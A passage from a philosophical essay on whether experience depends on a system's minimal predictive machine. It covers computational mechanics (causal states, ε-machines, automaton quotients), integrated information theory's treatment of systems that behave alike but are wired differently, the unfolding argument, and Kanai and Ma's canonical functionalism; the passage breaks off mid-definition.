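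Jesse Prinz (2003), in *Level-Headed Mysterianism and Artificial Experience*, is similarly sceptical that we can discover which level of organization matters for experience. Scientists may discover which brain processes accompany experience, but those processes can be described at psychological, neural and molecular levels. These levels occur together in ordinary people, so finding that experience accompanies one does not show which one matters. To separate them, someone would have to build a system that kept one level and changed another. The system might report vivid experiences, but it would do so only because it had the organization that produces such reports. Prinz recommends agnosticism about whether a computer could be conscious.

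Chalmers could reply that he never meant his arguments as tests, and that they can favour one grain of organization over another without any new observation, because it is implausible that Joe, whose neurons are gradually replaced with chips, would be so mistaken about his own experience. But this reasoning doesn't support a choice of grain when a replacement also changes the organization on which beliefs depend, and experiments offer little help in those cases. A replacement that made the person speak or act differently would be too coarse, but one that left the person reporting no change might be too coarse as well, because any device with the right outputs would produce the same report.

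## Computing minimal predictive states and what they discard

In the growing-device example, two states could replace twenty counting cells because the cells' only output showed whether the count was odd. Computational mechanics, a branch of statistical physics, provides a general method for finding the smallest set of states that predicts a system's outputs. The method works from the outputs, without assumptions about the parts that produced them.

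### Pasts that lead to the same future

Suppose someone has a complete record of a system's outputs so far and wants to predict the outputs to come. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, treat two pasts as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the future, that is, if

P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2)

for futures of every length. Each class of equivalent pasts is a *causal state*. The causal states, together with the probabilities of each output and of each move between states, form the minimal predictive machine, which Shalizi and Crutchfield call an *ε-machine*.

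The name "causal state" can mislead. Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in what they call the weakest sense that mathematics allows, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. An observer can work out the causal states without opening the system or changing anything inside it, so these states need not correspond to any of its parts.

A simple source of 0s and 1s shows how the definition works. After a 1, the source emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, it always emits a 1, so two 0s never occur in a row. Every past that ends in 1 gives the same probabilities for the future, whatever came before that 1. These pasts make up one causal state, which we can call *free*. The pasts that end in 0 make up the other, *forced*.

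The source enters the forced state only from the free state, and does so half the time. In the long run, the forced state is therefore half as probable as the free state, which gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The information stored in the current state is

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = log₂3 − 2/3 ≈ 0.918 bits.

This quantity is the state's *entropy*, roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify the state. Shalizi and Crutchfield call it the *statistical complexity* of the process and interpret it as the amount of memory the process keeps about its past.

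The source also produces new randomness. A fair choice contributes one bit and a forced output contributes none, so the average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 of a bit per step. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) gives the same figure.

A predictor must store 0.918 bits, but the past and the future share only about 0.252 bits of information. This is the difference between the uncertainty about the next symbol when the last symbol is unknown (0.918 bits) and when it is known (0.667 bits). *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) gives the exact value as log₂3 − 4/3. The predictor must store more than this because an output does not always identify the state that produced it. A 1 can come from either the free or the forced state, but the predictor must still distinguish them because they give different probabilities for the next symbol.

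### Why no other states do better

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved three results about causal states. One is that they are *sufficient*, meaning they predict the future as well as the entire past does. Sorting pasts into states discards some detail, which cannot improve a prediction, so no set of states can predict better than the whole past. Causal states predict equally well because they group only pasts that give identical probabilities for the future. Someone who knows that the source is forced can predict its outputs as well as someone who has a record of its last thousand symbols.

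Causal states are also *minimal*, meaning that no set of states that predicts equally well stores less information. Suppose a predictor puts free and forced pasts into a single state. Its best prediction is a 2/3 chance that the next symbol is 1, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.667 bits if it keeps them separate. Merging pasts with different futures always makes predictions worse, because a mixture of different probability distributions is more uncertain than those distributions are on average. A predictor that does as well as the causal states can therefore differ from them only by subdividing them.

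Subdividing causal states never reduces the information a predictor has to store. For example, a predictor that kept the last two symbols would have three states, 11, 01 and 10, each with probability 1/3. It would store log₂3 ≈ 1.585 bits and predict no better, because 11 and 01 give the same probabilities for future symbols. In general, if each state of another predictor lies within one causal state, its state determines the causal state, so it must store at least as much information.

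The third result is *uniqueness*. Suppose a rival set of states predicts as well as the causal states and stores as little information. The rival state determines the causal state, and because both contain the same amount of information, the causal state also determines the rival state. The two sets therefore match one to one and differ only in their names, except on pasts that have zero probability.

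These results apply to predicting futures of all lengths, where they are the standard account of optimal prediction. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) presents the ε-machine as the exact solution for predicting as well as possible with the least memory. If only the next few outputs matter, a smaller set of states may predict them just as well.

Shalizi and Crutchfield need minimality to treat stored information as a property of the process. Otherwise, they point out, someone could "trivially elaborate internal states" without changing the outputs, and the amount stored would grow without limit. This is a good reason for ignoring extra states when describing a pattern in a series of outputs, but not for thinking that a particular device lacks them. A device that keeps the last two symbols has three states, even though two would be enough to predict its output.

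### Machines that receive inputs

A brain's outputs depend on what happens to it, so an observer cannot predict them from past outputs alone. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extend the method to systems with inputs. A past now consists of all the inputs and outputs so far. Two pasts are equivalent if

P(future outputs | future inputs, past 1) = P(future outputs | future inputs, past 2)

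for every possible sequence of future inputs. The observer does not have to predict the inputs, only how the system would respond to them. Sufficiency, minimality and uniqueness still hold, and the proofs are much the same.

However, the amount of stored information now depends on the inputs as well as the system. Barnett and Crutchfield give the example of a device that outputs 1 only if its current and previous inputs are both 0. It has two causal states, one for each value of the previous input. If it receives only 1s, it stays in the same state and stores no information. If its inputs are fair coin flips, it stores one bit.

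For deterministic machines, a simpler construction merges internal states instead of pasts. Two states are equivalent if every finite sequence of inputs would produce the same outputs from either one. Merging equivalent states and removing any that the machine cannot reach from its starting state gives a smaller machine called the *quotient*. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, propose that if functionalism is true, experience depends on this quotient. They acknowledge that the construction is closely related to long-established methods for minimizing automata.

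The quotient has a definite next state for every input, because equivalent states move to equivalent states. If some input *i* took two equivalent states to states that were not equivalent, some input sequence *w* would produce different outputs from the new states. Then *i* followed by *w* would produce different outputs from the original states, so they could not have been equivalent.

Any two machines with the same input-output behaviour have the same quotient. A machine's remaining behaviour after a given input history is the output it would give after every possible continuation. The overall input-output behaviour determines this, however the machine works inside. Each state in the quotient corresponds to exactly one remaining behaviour, so if two machines behave alike, their quotients have the same states and transitions. Chalmers used this standard theorem to show how the choice of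 grain could turn functionalism back into behaviourism.

One can compute the quotient in a few steps:

1. Discard the states that the machine cannot reach.
2. Group the remaining states by their current output.
3. If the same input sends two members of a group to different groups, separate them.
4. Repeat the third step until no more groups split.

When a machine is random, merging its internal states can give a very different result from merging pasts. Suppose a device has two hidden states, H and K. From H it always emits a 1, then stays in H or moves to K with equal probability. From K it is equally likely to emit a 1 and stay or emit a 0 and return to H. H and K cannot merge, because only K can produce a 0 on the next step. But an observer who sees only the outputs cannot always tell which state the device is in. Just after a 0 it must be in H, but after a further *n* 1s in a row, the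 probability that it is in K is *n*/(*n* + 1). The chance that the next symbol is a 0 is half of that, so it is 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on as the run gets longer. Each run length gives a different prediction and therefore a different causal state. The two-state device thus has infinitely many causal states, because causal states describe what an observer can infer from the outputs.

Kanai and Ma mention this difference in starting point when they compare their quotient with causal states. The difference does not affect the deterministic machines in the examples below if the observer knows the starting state, because the input history then determines the internal state.

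### A machine that loses a bit

Kanai and Ma illustrate the quotient with a machine that reports whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. It has four states, *a* to *d*, and starts in *a*. The last two columns of the table assign each state a pair of bits, *p* and *q*, and are not part of Kanai and Ma's description.

| State | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | *p* | *q* |
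|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | even | *b* | *c* | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | even | *a* | *d* | 0 | 1 |
| *c* | odd | *d* | *a* | 1 | 0 |
| *d* | odd | *c* | *b* | 1 | 1 |

Grouping the states by output gives {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}. Input 0 takes each state to a state in the same group, and input 1 takes each state to a state in the other group. No input separates *a* from *b* or *c* from *d*, so the procedure stops with two states. The quotient keeps its state when it receives a 0 and switches when it receives a 1.

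Kanai and Ma describe the difference between *a* and *b* as an implementation detail that never affects future outputs. In the pairs of bits, that detail is the value of *q*. Input 1 flips only *p* and input 0 flips only *q*, so the machine consists of two independent one-bit counters, one for 1s and one for 0s. The output depends only on *p*. If an engineer built the machine with a separate register for each bit, the quotient would omit the register for *q*.

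The register that holds *q* changes whenever a 0 arrives and accurately records whether the number of 0s is odd. The quotient omits *q* only because nothing connects its register to the output. If the engineer connected the output to *q* instead, the quotient would keep *q* and delete *p*, although both registers would work exactly as before.

### One minimal machine, two wirings

The two-register machine loses no states when minimized. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) uses this machine. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, *y* becomes *x* XOR *u*, and the output is *x*. The current output reveals *x*, and the next one reveals *y*, whatever the input, so any two of the four states give different outputs either immediately or one step later.

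The procedure gives the same result. Grouping the states by output gives {A, B} and {C, D}. On input 0, the machine stays in A but goes from B to C, so A and B must be separated. It stays in D but goes from C to B, so C and D must be separated too. No two states can be merged, so the machine is already minimal.

The quotient nevertheless consists only of four labels and the transitions between them, with no registers. To turn it back into a two-register device, an engineer has to choose which pair of bits represents each label. *Working with Sequential Logic* (2005), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, gives the number of possible assignments as (2ⁿ)!/(2ⁿ − m)! for m states and n bits, which is 24 for four states and two bits.

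Many of these codes differ only by swapping the registers or exchanging 0 and 1 in one of them. Apart from such changes, there are three designs. Each register marks one of the three ways to divide the four states into two pairs: by the value of *x*, by the value of *y*, or by whether *x* and *y* agree. Each design uses two of these divisions, and the original device uses the values of *x* and *y*.

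The following redesign is an original example, which Kanai and Ma do not discuss. It replaces *y* with a register *z* that holds *x* XOR *y*, so *z* is 0 when *x* and *y* agree and 1 when they differ. The update rules for the new pair follow from the old ones:

- The new *x* equals the old *y*, which is the same as *x* XOR *z*.
- The new *z* equals the new *x* XOR the new *y*, which is *y* XOR *x* XOR *u*, or *z* XOR *u*.

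The labels, outputs and transitions stay the same, and only the bits that represent the labels change.

| Label | Output | Original registers *xy* | New registers *xz* | Next if *u* = 0 | Next if *u* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 00 | 00 | A | B |
| B | 0 | 01 | 01 | C | D |
| C | 1 | 10 | 11 | B | A |
| D | 1 | 11 | 10 | D | C |

If both devices start in A and receive the inputs 1, 0, 0, they go through the states A, B, C, B and give the outputs 0, 0, 1, 0. The original registers hold 00, 01, 10, 01 in turn, while the new ones hold 00, 01, 11, 01.

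The two devices are wired differently. In the original, each register affects the other, so signals can travel from *x* to *y* and back. In the redesign, *z* depends only on the input and its own previous value, and *x* depends on *z* and its own previous value. Signals between registers therefore travel only one way, from *z* to *x*. The third design, with registers for *y* and *z*, is also one-way between registers, but it needs an extra gate to compute the output *y* XOR *z*.

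The same trick does not work for every machine. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, had already shown that a device with feedback and one without it can share a state-transition diagram and differ only in how bits represent the states. They use *preserved partitions* to explain when this is possible. A partition of the states into groups is preserved if states that start in the same group always move to the same group as one another.

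The two-register machine preserves the partition {A, D} and {B, C}, because input 0 keeps every state in its group and input 1 moves every state to the other group. One register, *z*, can therefore track the group without any signal from the other register. Grouping the states by *x* does not work, because input 0 keeps A in its group but moves B out of that group. Grouping them by *y* also fails, because input 0 keeps A in the group with *y* = 0 but moves C out of it.

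Krohn and Rhodes proved that every automaton has a one-way design that behaves the same way, though it may need more states. Hanson and Walker wanted examples in which the number of states stays the same, so that nobody could attribute a difference in experience to a difference in size or memory. They were challenging integrated information theory, which implies that a system without feedback has no experience. They argued that a theory of consciousness should treat systems with the same transition diagram alike.

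The examples support the narrower conclusion that a diagram of transitions between whole states does not determine how the parts affect one another. Someone who thinks feedback between parts matters to experience can accept this and conclude that the diagram leaves out something important.

The minimal machine does not even determine how many parts a device that implements it has. The wheel with four stops runs the same transitions with a single moving part. An engineer could also use four registers, one for each label, with exactly one set to 1 at any time. All these devices have the same quotient, so no property of the quotient can distinguish them.

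### Speed, history and unused states

The minimal machine omits physical speed as well as idle parts and wiring. Its transitions have an order but no duration, so a device that takes a microsecond for each step has the same quotient as one that takes a year. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove their theorems for discrete time, though they expect a continuous-time version to be possible. Kanai and Ma allow that the timescale may matter to experience, in which case they would add it to the description. One way is to record the outputs against an external clock, so that slow and fast devices produce different records.

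The minimal machine also omits any history that makes no difference to prediction. For the source that never emits two 0s in a row, only the last symbol matters, however long the past. Distant events can matter in other processes, such as one Barnett and Crutchfield describe in which 1s always come in blocks of even length. To predict the next symbol, an observer has to know whether the current run of 1s is odd or even, no matter how long ago it began. This process has two causal states, with the same probabilities as before, 2/3 and 1/3, and it stores the same 0.918 bits.

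Chalmers's discussion of history concerned pasts that leave no trace in the present, but the quotient can also delete traces that exist. In the parity machine, *q* is a physical trace of the 0s that have arrived, and the quotient omits it because it never affects the output. Similarly, a quotient based on behaviour would omit a mark that a memory had left in someone's brain if no possible stimulus could make that mark affect what the person did.

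The quotient keeps the machine's responses to inputs that never arrive. Wedging the two-register device in its unused state 11 changes the quotient, because the wedge would have altered the device's response to some other sequence of inputs. Maudlin's objection about idle machinery therefore applies to theories that tie experience to the quotient, as long as some input could bring the machinery into use. If no input could, the quotient leaves the machinery out and stays the same when the machinery is blocked.

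### The choice of what to predict

For a given choice of inputs and outputs, a system has only one minimal machine. A different choice can give a different machine, even if nothing inside the system changes. The parity machine and the two-register machine both show this.

| Machine | Recorded output | States in the quotient |
|---|---|---|
| Parity machine | *p* | 2 |
| Parity machine | *q* | 2 |
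| Parity machine | *p* and *q* | 4 |
| Two-register machine | *x* at every step | 4 |
| Two-register machine | *x* at every second step | 2 |
| Two-register machine | *z* = *x* XOR *y* at every step | 2 |

Recording *x* only at every second step removes half of the states. Over two steps with inputs *u* and then *v*, *x* becomes *x* XOR *u* and *y* becomes *y* XOR *v*, so the registers behave as two independent bits, much like those of the parity machine. The value of *y* reaches the output only at unrecorded steps, so the quotient at this coarser timescale omits *y*, which is essential when every step is recorded.

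The same choice arises for a brain, on a far larger scale. Suppose the inputs are sensory signals and the outputs are muscle contractions. Two brain states then merge if no sequence of sensory signals would ever lead to different movements or, in a noisy brain, to different probabilities of movement.

The quotient keeps two states separate if a person could ever report a difference between them or would react differently because of it, since speech is a kind of movement and the possible inputs include every question that anyone could ask. It merges only states whose differences never affect the muscles. For example, two states might differ in whether one neuron fires, but later activity might erase every effect of that difference before it influenced a movement.

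Suppose the outputs include the activity of every neuron. If even one neuron is active in one state and silent in another, the outputs differ immediately, so the two states cannot merge. If neurons have no relevant states besides active and silent, the quotient keeps every brain state that the brain's inputs can produce. If synaptic strengths or chemical concentrations also matter, states that differ only in these merge when the difference would never change any neuron's activity.

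The contrast is greatest if a disease permanently stops all the muscles from responding to the brain. No stimulus would then affect movement, so the quotient based on muscles would have a single state. The quotient based on neurons could be as large as before, because the brain could still go through all its usual states.

Kanai and Ma acknowledge that different choices of inputs, outputs, interventions and timescale can yield different quotients. They don't consider the quotient arbitrary, because a theory of consciousness is supposed to specify which interactions matter, and the mathematics then determines which states are equivalent. This answers the worry that an observer could group the states in any way, but for a brain the result still depends on which outputs are chosen. If the outputs are muscle movements, the quotient discards everything that never affects a muscle, and the claim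 that it fixes experience is close to the behavioural reading of Chalmers's grain condition. If the outputs are the activity of every neuron, the quotient keeps every difference in neural activity, and the claim is close to Chalmers's own claim about the neural level. The theorems apply equally to both choices, so they give no reason to prefer one.

Recording more variables also does not show which of them belong to separate parts. If an observer records *x* and *y* from the original two-register device, he finds that each depends on the other. If he records *x* and *z* instead, he finds that *z* affects *x* but *x* never affects *z*, although the device has no register for *z*. The two records are equally accurate, and each predicts the outputs perfectly.

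## Comparing systems that behave alike but are built differently

The two-register machine and its one-way redesign give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, they could still differ in experience. Both supporters and critics of the theory have compared small machines that behave alike but are wired differently.

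### What integrated information theory measures

Integrated information theory identifies experience with a system's *cause-effect structure*, the ways its units, singly and in groups, constrain one another's past and future states. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) begin with properties they take every experience to have, such as unity and structure, and require the physical system behind an experience to have corresponding properties. To find the cause-effect structure, a scientist would put the units into each of their possible states and record what happens next, so the structure also depends on states the system never enters in practice.

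The measure of unity is how much less the system's present state would determine about its previous and next states if one part's influence on another were cut. The cut that does the least damage sets the system's score, φₛ. In the theory, a set of units is a *complex* if it scores higher than any overlapping set, and only complexes have experience. Another number, Φ, adds up the structure inside a complex to measure how much experience it has.

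A system whose signals travel only one way scores zero as a whole. In the redesigned machine, *z* affects *x* but *x* never affects *z*, so cutting the influence of *x* on *z* changes nothing. Because the score depends on the least damaging cut, it is zero. The original machine has a line in each direction, and cutting either one changes what the machine does, so its score can be positive.

### Same transitions, different mechanisms

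Hanson and Walker's simplest example has two units that each read the current values of both. One is an AND gate, which turns on if both units were on, and the other is an OR gate, which turns on if at least one was on. The states 00, 01 and 11 stay as they are, and 10 becomes 01. In the one-way version, a unit that keeps its own value replaces the AND gate. The same three states stay as they are, but 10 becomes 11. Exchanging the labels 01 and 11 in one diagram makes it identical to the other. The original pair has a positive score in every state, but the one-way pair has a score of zero.

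The main example has three units with feedback. Two turn on when their inputs agree, and one turns on when its inputs differ. In the one-way version, one unit flips at every step, a second keeps its value, and a third copies the second. Nothing connects the flipping unit to the other two, so the theory denies that this version is a single subject.

However, these machines do very little. After the first step, both versions of the three-unit machine alternate between two states forever, with no input except the passage of time. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) gives a less trivial example, an eight-state controller for an electronic tollbooth. A circuit with feedback has a positive score in every state, while a strictly one-way circuit that does the same job has a score of zero.

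Supporters of the theory regard such cases as a reason to look beyond the transition diagram. *Causal Composition* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2019) examines all 8! = 40,320 reversible machines with three binary units, in which each of the eight states has exactly one predecessor. Of these, 7! = 5,040 go through all eight states in a single cycle. These cyclic machines have identical transition diagrams apart from the labels, and in each the present state completely determines the next, giving the maximum of 3 bits of information about it. But the machines differ in how integrated they are on a simplified version of the theory's measure, and some have no integration.

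An ordinary three-bit binary counter belongs to this family. The first unit flips at every step, the second flips whenever the first is on, and the third flips whenever the first two are both on. Signals never travel back from a later unit to an earlier one, so the counter as a whole scores zero, although other machines with the same eight-state cycle score above zero.

Albantakis and Tononi also looked at what the parts of a machine determine. In one cyclic machine, each pair of units determines the next value of a different unit, so together the pairs cover all three. In another, the parts correctly determine the next values of only two units, although the state of the whole machine still determines all three. An observer could work out the missing value from the whole state, but Albantakis and Tononi argue that the information is not available to the machine itself, because it has no mechanism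 that makes the inference. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) applies this reasoning to three other machines that share a transition diagram and concludes that they are not equivalent in experience.

Hanson and Walker would object that this makes experience depend on labels that have no effect on the computation. But the labels matter once a machine is part of a larger system. Albantakis and Tononi connected three units representing an agent to a fourth representing its environment. When they replaced the agent with another machine that had the same transition diagram, the combined system behaved differently, because the environment was still connected to particular units. They had to change the environment's mechanism as well to restore the original behaviour. This shows that the labels correspond to real physical differences, but it doesn't show that those differences affect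 experience.

### A computer that simulates four units

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a small integrated system with a computer that simulates it. The system has four binary units, P, Q, R and S, which form a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer has 117 units. Four registers hold the simulated values of P, Q, R and S, and others store the rules of the simulated system. A selector circuit combines the values with the rules to find the next state, and a clock controls when the registers change. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the system.

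The computer as a whole has a Φ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Findlay and colleagues then made the four-unit system follow Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells, and reprogrammed the computer to match. The cause-effect structure of the four units changed a great deal, while the computer's stayed much the same. Marshall and colleagues report that grouping the computer's parts into larger units does not help, partly because its signals have to pass through bottlenecks. These results are calculated from the theory, so they do not test whether the theory is right.

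The result conflicts directly with organizational invariance. The computer's four registers are separate physical parts, and each takes its next value according to the rule for the corresponding unit, whatever the four current values are. If we count eight updates as one step, the computer appears to meet Chalmers's conditions for implementing the four-component automaton, just as a single homunculus does by keeping a slip of paper for each neuron. If so, Chalmers's principle implies that the computer also has whatever experience the four units have because of this organization.

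A defender of integrated information theory can reply that the registers affect one another only through a shared selector, whereas the original units affect one another directly. Chalmers requires components to depend on one another in the right way but does not restrict how that dependence arises. In integrated information theory, how it arises is part of the structure that fixes experience. Comparing the systems therefore requires choosing between these two accounts of organization, even when the systems' components follow exactly the same rules.

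Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, point out that if integrated information theory is correct, something could function exactly like a person and have no experience. They ask what use experience would then be, and how evolution could have favoured it. Marshall and colleagues suggest that evolutionary pressure could explain why function and experience go together in humans. A network with feedback can often do the same job as a one-way network with far fewer units, so animals might have evolved integrated brains because they are compact.

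### The unfolding argument

A system with feedback can keep information by sending it round a loop. A one-way network can keep the same information for a limited time by passing it along a row of units. In the two-register machine started at 00, the output is 1 exactly when an odd number of 1s occurred among the inputs two steps ago, four steps ago, and so on back to the start. A row of six cells can reproduce this output for seven steps. Each new input enters the first cell and moves along by one cell per step, and the output is 1 when an odd number of the second, fourth and sixth cells contain a 1. On the eighth step, the first input should still count, but it has dropped off the end of the row.

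Replacing loops with rows in this way is called *unfolding*. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi used it in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014) to compare a strongly integrated system with a one-way network that gave the same outputs over at least four steps. They accepted that an unconscious system could behave like a conscious one.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, turned this consequence into an objection. Their target was any theory that makes experience depend on causal structure, including Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, on which experience requires feedback in the brain. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, quote the argument in full. Its premises are, in substance:

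1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which are based on subjects' reports.
2. For any system with feedback, there is a one-way system with the same input-output function.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two systems except by measuring what happens inside them.
4. Scientists cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates experience, because the brain basis of experience is what they are trying to discover.

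Suppose a person and her unfolded twin take part in the same experiment. Both press a button when a faint red square appears, and both describe it in the same words. A theory that requires feedback implies that only the person saw anything. If its supporters accept the twin's reports as evidence of experience, the theory is false. If they reject the reports, no experiment could show that they were wrong about the twin, which Doerig and colleagues think puts the theory outside science.

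### Replies to the argument

Some critics question whether the two systems are equivalent. In 2021 Marius Usher argued that the equivalence holds for fixed functions from inputs to outputs, but not for how networks react when someone disturbs their structure. In the small example, flipping the value of *x* in the two-register machine changes every second output from then on, while flipping a cell in the row changes at most three outputs, because the error soon reaches the end. An experimenter could therefore tell the systems apart by intervening. However, such an experiment reveals their wiring, and someone who accepts the fourth premise will still ask why the wiring should count as evidence about experience.

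Aaron Schurger, who helped to write the original argument, has since argued with Vikas O'Reilly-Shah and Alessandro Selvitella that it has a limit. In work from 2025, which *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) cites, they consider networks whose connections change with use, as the brain's do. A one-way network with fixed connections can't be equivalent to such a system in general, because the system's response to an input depends on how its past has altered it. They conclude that experiments can still investigate whether feedback matters, without concluding that it does. The limit is less of an obstacle for a run of fixed length. If the connection strengths take a finite number of values, one can treat them as part of the system's state and unfold them too, though the resulting network may be enormous.

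Another reply, from Usher and colleagues, is that the argument would put functionalism outside science as well. Functionalists usually hold that mental states depend on the algorithm, but different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, as in Block's lookup table. If experiments on behaviour cannot separate systems with different wiring, they cannot separate systems with different algorithms either. The argument's defenders call themselves functionalists, but Usher and colleagues think that its premises are closer to behaviourism.

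In *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel extended the problem to theories of consciousness in general. To test a theory, a scientist uses it to predict a subject's experience from data about the subject's internal workings, then compares the prediction with the experience inferred from the subject's reports. If the reports and the internal data can vary independently, the scientist can substitute a system that gives the same reports but for which the theory predicts a different experience. Any theory that makes informative predictions will then be wrong about some system. If the prediction instead depends strictly on the reports, the predicted and inferred experiences will always match, and no experiment could falsify the theory. A theory that makes experience depend only on behaviour therefore avoids the unfolding argument but cannot be tested in this way.

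Hoel (2026) has since used a related classification to look for machines that are unlikely to be conscious. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* argues that a lookup table has almost no internal activity for a theory of consciousness to use. A theory could credit the table with experience because of the information it stores, but then a book might be conscious too. If the theory instead requires that the information be available for producing behaviour, it is in effect behaviourist. This argument shifts the burden of proof to anyone who thinks that behaviour is enough for consciousness, but it gives no reason to think that feedback is what the table would need to be conscious.

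Usher and colleagues recommend testing theories on humans and leaving very different systems aside for now. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) similarly predicts that the dispute will depend on how well each theory explains human consciousness. Testing on humans is a good answer to the charge that theories about causal structure are unscientific. Scientists can disrupt feedback in people whose reports they have independent reason to trust, and see whether the results fit a theory's predictions. But if two theories explained everything about humans equally well and disagreed only about unfolded twins, scientists would have to choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity.

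The unfolding argument thus shows that reports alone cannot settle whether an unfolded twin has experience. Concluding that the twin's experience must be the same as the person's also requires assuming that every difference experience makes shows up in reports. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption easier to see by placing behaviour, computation and causal structure on separate levels of description. People who disagree about the twin may agree on every fact about it and disagree only about which level fixes experience. Kanai and Ma's original quotient treated the person and the twin as equivalent, but they now think it probably misses differences that matter.

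### Replacement by conventional computers

In 2015 Michael Cerullo argued that integrated information theory is vulnerable to the fading and dancing qualia arguments because it is not a form of computational functionalism. Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also uses gradual neuron replacement to criticize the theory's rejection of functionalism.

According to integrated information theory, a silicon brain with the same cause-effect structure as a person's would have the same experience. This is not guaranteed if the replacement parts produce the right signals in a different way. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, hold that a conventional computer simulating a brain would lack the brain's experience, because the computer would probably break up into many small complexes.

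Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with tiny conventional processors, each of which sends its neighbours the signals that the neuron would have sent. According to the theory, a group of small parts can count as one larger unit only if the group is itself integrated, and a processor built like the 117-unit computer may not be. The person's main complex could therefore lose a member with each replacement, and the person's experience would shrink while every remaining neuron worked as before. Partway through, the person would be like Joe, badly wrong about their own experience.

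Defenders of the theory can accept that Joe is wrong. On their view, reports depend on what a system does, while experience depends on what it is, so surgery that changes what a system is but preserves what it does can change experience without changing reports. Schwitzgebel's objection to the fading argument supports them, because processors that return the normal signals would produce the normal judgments whether or not experience had faded. Defenders can also accept that experience might disappear suddenly. On the theory, only the highest-scoring set of units has experience, so a tiny loss could make the main complex score just below a much smaller set inside it. Experience would then collapse when a single neuron was replaced, without any special law about that neuron.

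Another answer is that Joe's beliefs would fade too. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), conscious thoughts, like colours and sounds, are parts of the cause-effect structure. When most of that structure has gone, Joe may have no conscious judgment left to be mistaken, even though his mouth still produces the words. But, as with the growing device, this answer doesn't help if the surgeons replace only the visual areas, because the neurons that support his conscious thoughts still receive their usual signals.

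The switch in the dancing argument leads to the same result. If surgeons alternate between a visual circuit made of neurons and one made of processors, the theory implies that the person's experience may change greatly with each switch, although he never judges that it has. The memory objection of van Heuveln and colleagues would make this implication easier to accept.

The theory has a similar consequence for brains that contain no silicon. Marshall and colleagues predict that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could fire, but not if something prevents them from firing. If a drug briefly blocked only neurons that would have stayed silent anyway, every other neuron would receive the same signals and the person's judgments would be unchanged, but the theory implies that the experience would be different. If the difference could be large, the theory conflicts with Chalmers's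 premise that a rational, attentive person would notice it, so anyone who finds that premise compelling has a reason to reject the theory.

### Replacing parts and unfolding a system

The fading and dancing qualia arguments apply most clearly when each replacement part plays the same role as the original. Each chip takes its neuron's place in the network, so if two neurons excited each other, the chips that replace them do too. This preserves the loops between neurons, whatever happens inside each chip.

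Unfolding does not preserve these roles. In the row of six cells, no cell plays the role of *x* or *y*, and each input moves from one cell to the next instead of circulating between two registers. In a larger network, unfolding turns a neuron that takes part in a loop for 100 steps into 100 separate units, one for each step. Surgeons therefore have no single device to install in the neuron's place, and no series of one-neuron replacements turns a brain into its unfolded version.

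| Comparison | Same transitions between whole states | Each component's role preserved | Score of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain with neurons or equivalent chips | Yes | Yes | Depends on the insides of the chips |
| Four units and the computer simulating them | Yes, every eight updates | Yes, on Chalmers's definition | Positive for the units, zero for the computer |
| AND/OR pair and its one-way version | Yes | No | Positive, then zero |
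| Three-unit machines with one eight-state cycle | Yes | No | Varies, sometimes zero |
| Network with feedback and its unfolded twin | No | No | Positive, then zero |

Surgeons could still unfold just one region of the brain. The unfolded region would be a version of the growing device, so the fading argument applies to it only if the person's beliefs do not depend on the region's internal loops. If the visual areas meet that condition, a supporter of recurrent processing theory has to explain how someone whose visual areas were unfolded could lose all visual experience yet remain rational and convinced that he could see.

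A theory that requires feedback between neurons is compatible with organizational invariance, because any system that shares a brain's organization at the level of neurons also shares its feedback. Integrated information theory is not compatible with the principle, because two systems whose components follow the same rules can have different cause-effect structures.

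## Whether experience could depend on the minimal predictive machine alone

A network with feedback and its unfolded twin have different parts and wiring, but they can have the same minimal predictive machine. If experience depends on that machine alone, two networks that share it must have the same experience. Kanai and Ma proposed in May 2026 that functionalists should think of experience this way, and revised the proposal a month later.

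### Canonical functionalism

Kanai and Ma introduce their proposal, *canonical functionalism*, with the example of an elevator controller. The controller may consist of relays or a microprocessor, and either kind can be in the state "doors open at floor 3, with a request waiting from floor 7". That state is defined by what would happen next. For example, pressing the alarm button would start emergency mode, and otherwise the elevator would probably go up. Two settings of the hardware count as one state if they would lead to the same outputs whatever anyone did.

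The claim about experience has the same form. Let C(S, x) be any fact about the experience of system S in state x, such as whether S is conscious, to what degree, or what its experience is like. If state x of S and state y of another system T would give the same outputs after every finite sequence of inputs, then

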